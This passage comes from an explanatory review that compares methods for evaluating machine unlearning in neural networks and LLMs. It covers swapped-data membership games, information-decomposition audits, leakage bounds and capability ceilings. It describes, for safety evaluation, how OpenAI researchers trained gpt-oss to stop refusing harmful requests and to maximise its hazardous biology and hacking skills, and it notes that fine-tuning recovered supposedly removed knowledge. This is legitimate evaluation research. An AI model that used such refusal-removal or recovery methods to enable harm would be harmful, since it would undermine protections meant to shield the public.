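Unroll matches retraining on membership inference but almost always fails the new test, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing measures overrate it. Yet its accuracy on the forgotten images is six points above the retrained model's, so simply comparing accuracy would have raised doubts. Random Labels is more worrying because it usually passes the new test, even though its accuracy on the forgotten images is almost as high as Unroll's. Assigning random labels may have changed how spread out the images are without removing much of what the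 model learned from them.

The test needs no labels and no extra training, and running it on 100 samples of 1,000 images takes about 20 seconds. But it assumes that the forget set is a random sample of the training data. Documents about one hazardous subject resemble each other whether or not the model has trained on them, which would lower the statistic and could make them look unseen. The signal was also weaker early in training, before the networks had fitted their data closely. Large language models are often trained on a document only once or a few times, so their signal may be weak too.

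### A game with swapped data

Membership inference has a similar problem with unrepresentative samples. An attack may label some images "forgotten" because they are unusual, even if the model never saw them. MUSE corrects for this by comparing the result with a reference model's. *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) corrects for it by swapping the data.

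They describe a game of the kind cryptographers use to define security. The developer divides a dataset at random into a retain set, a forget set and an unseen set of the same size as the forget set. The developer trains on the first two and then removes the forget set. An adversary receives the unlearned model and examples from either the forget set or the unseen set, and has to guess which. The developer then swaps the roles of those two sets and plays again. Let a₁ and a₂ be the shares of forgotten examples that the adversary labels "forgotten" in the two rounds, and b₁ and b₂ the shares of unseen examples. The adversary's advantage is

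$$\mathrm{Adv} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|(a_1-b_1)+(a_2-b_2)\big|.$$

Suppose there are six images, A to F, and the attack labels A, E and F "forgotten" when given a model retrained on the retain set. If A, B and C are the forgotten images, a₁ is 1/3 and b₁ is 2/3. After the swap, D, E and F are the forgotten images, so a₂ is 2/3, b₂ is 1/3, and the advantage is zero. The advantage is always zero with retraining, because the retrained model depends only on the retain set, which the swap doesn't change. Now suppose a removal method leaves a trace that makes the attack also label B "forgotten" whenever B was in the forget set. Then a₁ rises to 2/3, and the advantage is 1/6.

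The full definition averages over every possible division of the data and takes the most successful adversary. A method's "unlearning quality" is 1 minus that adversary's advantage, so retraining scores 1. Tu and colleagues also prove that certified removal limits the advantage to

$$2\left(1-\frac{2-2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}\right).$$

With δ = 0, this is about 0.1 for ε = 0.1. Above an ε of about 1.1, it exceeds 1 and gives no guarantee. Their main experiments use an ε of at least 50, so the drop in quality they observe as ε grows is consistent with the theorem but hardly tests it.

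Nobody can try every adversary, so Tu and colleagues use the best of several known attacks. On CIFAR-10, retraining scored 0.993 and SSD 0.888, but a model from which nothing had been removed still scored 0.587. They attribute this partly to weak attacks. They set no passing score, and a high score may only mean that nobody has tried the right attack.

The game doesn't need a retrained reference, but it still requires retraining. The developer may already have the model for the first round, but the second round needs a model trained on the retain set and the formerly unseen set. Training that model takes at least as much computation as training a reference on the retain set alone. Tu and colleagues trained three models for each division, and some of their attacks needed further "shadow" models, trained on separate data to imitate the target. Reserving data for these purposes left about 30%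 of CIFAR-10 for training, and accuracy was 66%, compared with 85% when they used the full dataset.

The score therefore describes a removal method more than any model the developer will release. A developer could use it to choose a method with less compute, because the ranking of methods stayed mostly the same on smaller datasets. But swapping requires forgotten and unseen examples to be interchangeable, so the guarantee no longer holds when the forget set is a whole class or subject.

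### Information that both models share

An audit can also compare the unlearned model with the original, which the developer already has. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) ask how much the internal features of both models reveal about which examples the developer wanted to remove.

Let Y be 1 if an example belongs to the forget set and 0 if it doesn't, and let B and U be the features that the original and unlearned models compute for it. The information about Y in each model splits into a part that only that model has and a part that both share:

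$$I(Y;B) = I_{B\text{ only}} + I_{\text{shared}}, \qquad I(Y;U) = I_{U\text{ only}} + I_{\text{shared}}.$$

The part found only in the original model is "unlearned knowledge", and the shared part is "residual knowledge". To estimate the shared part, the auditor trains two simple classifiers, or probes, to predict Y. Probe f₁ uses B and probe f₂ uses U, and a penalty pushes them to give the same prediction for every example. If H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before looking at either model, and the other two terms are the probes' average prediction errors, then

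$$I_{\text{shared}} = H(Y) - \min_{f_1=f_2}\tfrac{1}{2}\big[H_{f_1}(Y\mid B)+H_{f_2}(Y\mid U)\big].$$

If half the examples belong to the forget set, H(Y) is 1 bit. If the best pair of matching probes has an average error of 0.59 bits, the residual knowledge is 0.41 bits.

Gradient ascent gave that result on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on TOFU. NPO left 0.26 bits of residual knowledge and RMU left 0.08, compared with 0.002 for a retrained model. All of these methods had a forget quality of at least 0.55, far above TOFU's threshold of 0.05, so the audit revealed differences that the benchmark did not. Residual knowledge also correlated with how often attackers recovered the forgotten material by fine-tuning on harmless text. The correlations were 0.60 to 0.71 across three model families, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a membership inference test.

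The audit doesn't require a retrained model, but a retrained model's result provides a reference point for interpreting the scores. The residual should ideally be zero, but there is no agreed threshold for passing. The estimate is also a lower bound, as Goel, Ritter and Gurevych acknowledge. A high value is evidence that information remains, but a low one may mean that simple probes couldn't find it. This caveat matters for RMU's low score, because Deeb and Roger recovered most of the facts that RMU was supposed to have removed from another Llama model.

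It is also unclear what the probes detect. In the paper's examples, they separate forgotten questions from retained ones. The original model trained on both, with nothing to mark one group for deletion, so the probes must rely partly on the questions' content, such as the authors' names. Those names are also in the input to a model that never trained on those authors, so the retrained model's near-zero score is surprising.

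This matters more for a hazardous subject. If an auditor defined Y as whether a text is about pathogens, residual information about Y would be high even in a model without the dangerous knowledge, because almost any model competent in English can identify such texts. Rathi and Radford's filtered models, for example, had little medical knowledge but could still recognise medical questions.

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych also use the two probes to decide when the unlearned model should decline to answer. If the probes give probabilities p₁ and p₂ that a question belongs to the forget set, its risk score is

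$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p_1+p_2)\,\big(1-|p_1-p_2|\big).$$

A question with probabilities of 0.92 and 0.85 scores 0.82, while one with 0.95 and 0.17 scores 0.12 because the unlearned model no longer seems to recognise it. Declining the high-risk questions raised RMU's forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83. But computing the score requires features from the original model for every question, so the developer would have to keep running that model, which still contains the forgotten data.

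### How often does a forgotten answer come out?

Tests of a model's answers usually use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word. Most chatbots choose words at random according to their probabilities, so a user who repeats a question may get an answer that did not appear in the test. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) sample many answers to each question and calculate an upper limit on the chance of a leak.

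Suppose s out of n sampled answers contain the forgotten information. The limit is the leak probability p at which seeing s leaks or fewer would have only a small probability α:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{s}\binom{n}{i}p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i}=\alpha.$$

If none of the n answers leaks, the upper limit on the leak rate is p = 1 − α^(1/n). With 1,024 answers and α = 0.01, the limit is 0.45%. The method assumes nothing about the model, and the limit holds with at least 99% probability.

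Some leaks are partial, so Scholten and colleagues have a second limit for scores between 0 and 1, such as the overlap between an answer and the forgotten text. If F_n(x) is the share of sampled answers that score at most x, the probability that the next answer scores higher is at most

$$1-F_n(x)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

This limit is less precise. With the same 1,024 answers it can't fall below 4.7%, even if every answer scores zero.

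Scholten and colleagues tested a Llama 2 model from which other researchers had removed knowledge of Harry Potter. Greedy decoding suggested that the removal had worked, but for 38% of the questions the upper limit on leakage was above 10%. On one TOFU question, pairs of removal methods with the same greedy score had very different distributions of sampled answers.

A low limit may not be low enough for someone who can ask repeatedly. If the probability of a leak is p, the chance of at least one leak in k attempts is

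$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If p is 0.45%, a user who asks 1,000 times has a 99% chance of seeing a leak. Showing with 99% confidence that p is below one in a million would take about 4.6 million answers to a single question with no leaks. *Leak@k* (2025) criticises the earlier work for averaging leakage over single answers instead of modelling how it grows with repeated attempts. The formula above partly addresses this, at least where each answer either leaks or doesn't. *Leak@k* also objects that the earlier scores don't check whether an answer recovers the meaning of the forgotten information, which is a fair criticism of scores that measure word overlap.

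Calculating the limits requires only questions, correct answers and a way to recognise a leak. The limits can be used for harmful behaviour as well as forgotten facts, and Scholten and colleagues applied them to toxic answers. But each limit covers one exact prompt, so a rephrased question needs a new sample. The limits also don't show what would happen after further training.

They also favour models that behave unlike a reference. To reduce leaks, Scholten and colleagues trained the model to give less varied answers to questions it was meant to forget. A model that always gives the same wrong answer would leak less than TOFU's reference models, which guess, but its lack of variety would reveal which questions the developer had targeted.

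### Absolute limits on a capability

For hazardous capabilities, a developer can also do without the forget set and instead choose a limit on what the model can do. The simplest limit is a score no better than guessing on a knowledge test such as WMDP.

A model that scores at chance after removal may still know some of the answers. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share q of four-choice questions and guesses the rest. Its expected score is 0.25 + 0.75q. On a test with 1,300 questions, luck can easily move the score by 2.4 percentage points, so a model that knows about 40 of the answers may be indistinguishable from one that knows none.

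The score can also overstate or understate what a model knows. A model with no relevant knowledge can score well above 25% by choosing the longest answer, a shortcut that O'Brien and colleagues found in WMDP, while the RMU model that Feng and colleagues cite scored near chance with most of its knowledge intact. The score also doesn't measure how well a model uses facts that a user supplies.

A more demanding test is to train the model to be as dangerous as possible and then measure how dangerous it is. OpenAI researchers did this before the company published the weights of its gpt-oss models (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

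They worked mainly on the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. First they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to solve problems from public and private datasets, including WMDP. They also had another OpenAI model, o3, put errors into laboratory protocols and trained gpt-oss-120b to find them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges.

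Training on WMDP makes sense here because an attacker could do the same, but the benchmark can then no longer serve as the test. Wallace and colleagues used other tests, such as finding faults in unpublished laboratory protocols and answering long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat.

The limit was OpenAI's "High" threshold, which for biology means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a group of the company's safety advisers reviewed the results and concluded that the model had not reached this threshold in either field. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the threshold, and on the company's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the others. In simulated computer networks, none of the models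 completed an attack without hints.

Passing this test is stronger evidence of safety than a low score before fine-tuning. But it shows only that OpenAI's attempts stayed below the limit, and a better attacker might do more. Wallace and colleagues note that their training data was small, their tools were simple, and further pretraining on the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out might have helped. Most of the tests also measure harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks.

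A pass also doesn't show that any removal worked, since a generally weak model would pass too. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the amount of text from several other biology datasets. To see whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not done this, and found similar biology scores. The comparison is weak evidence about the halving's effect, because a proper reference model would differ from gpt-oss only in the biology data, and o4-mini may differ in many ways.

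### What does a release add?

OpenAI also asked whether publishing gpt-oss would give attackers anything they couldn't already get. Wallace and colleagues compared it with three models whose weights were already public: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these did about as well as gpt-oss before its dangerous fine-tuning. The fine-tuned version generally scored highest, though often by a small margin. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, the fine-tuned version scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological risk but wouldn't greatly advance what open models could do.

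The other models weren't given the same fine-tuning as gpt-oss, so the comparison probably underestimated what attackers could already do and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. This makes the conclusion more cautious. Noise has the opposite effect, because some of the results were uncertain by several percentage points and an imprecise test is more likely to find no clear difference.

This comparison also has a counterfactual, but not the one behind the retraining standard. A reference model shows what the model would have been like without certain data. Comparison with available models shows what attackers could do if the developer released nothing. Let H(θ) again be a model's hazardous ability, and let 𝓜 be the set of models that attackers can already use. The two comparisons are

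$$H(\theta_u)-H(\theta_r) \qquad\text{and}\qquad H(\theta_u)-\max_{m\in\mathcal{M}}H(m).$$

Either difference can be large while the other is zero or negative. In these invented examples, the developer's absolute limit is 50.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model's hazardous ability | 60 | 40 |
| Reference model's | 45 | 40 |
| Best available model's | 62 | 20 |
| Difference from the reference | 15 | 0 |
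| Added by the release | −2 | 20 |
| Below the limit of 50? | No | Yes |

Although the removal failed for model A, releasing it gives attackers nothing new, whereas releasing model B doubles what they can do even though B matches its reference perfectly.

Each release changes which models are available, so a developer who looks only at what its own model adds beyond them can justify almost any total increase in risk if each step is small enough. If ten successive releases each add three points, attackers gain 30, although no single release looks like a major change. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. Comparison with available models is also less relevant for a model that stays behind an interface, because its developer can monitor use and withdraw access.

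### The alternatives side by side

The next table includes certified removal and Deeb and Roger's test with independent facts, since neither needs a retrained model. The tests for traces of training data don't cover capabilities well, and no capability test can show whose data the model learned from, so a developer concerned about both needs at least one test of each kind.

| Alternative | Needs a forget set? | Needs a reference model? | What else it needs | Addresses capabilities? | What a pass leaves open |
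|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified removal | Yes | No | A procedure with a proof | No | Abilities that retraining would also produce |
| Subset independence | Yes, a random sample | No | Known training and unseen data | No | Influence that doesn't affect the statistic |
| Game with swapped data | Yes, a random sample | No, but at least one more full training run | Membership inference attacks | No | Stronger attacks |
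| Information decomposition | Yes | No, except to calibrate the scale | The original model and two probes | Not well | Information that the probes miss |
| Limits on leakage | Only questions and answers | No | Many sampled answers | Partly | Other prompts and further training |
| Independent facts | Yes, facts that don't reveal one another | No | Fine-tuning on some of the facts | Knowledge, but not most skills | Facts hidden separately |
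| Chance-level score | No | No | A knowledge test | Knowledge only | Suppressed knowledge and practical skills |
| Ceiling after fine-tuning | No | No | Extensive fine-tuning and a chosen limit | Yes | Better attackers and untested tasks |
| Comparison with available models | No | No | Other models, ideally fine-tuned too | Yes | Whether the total risk is acceptable |
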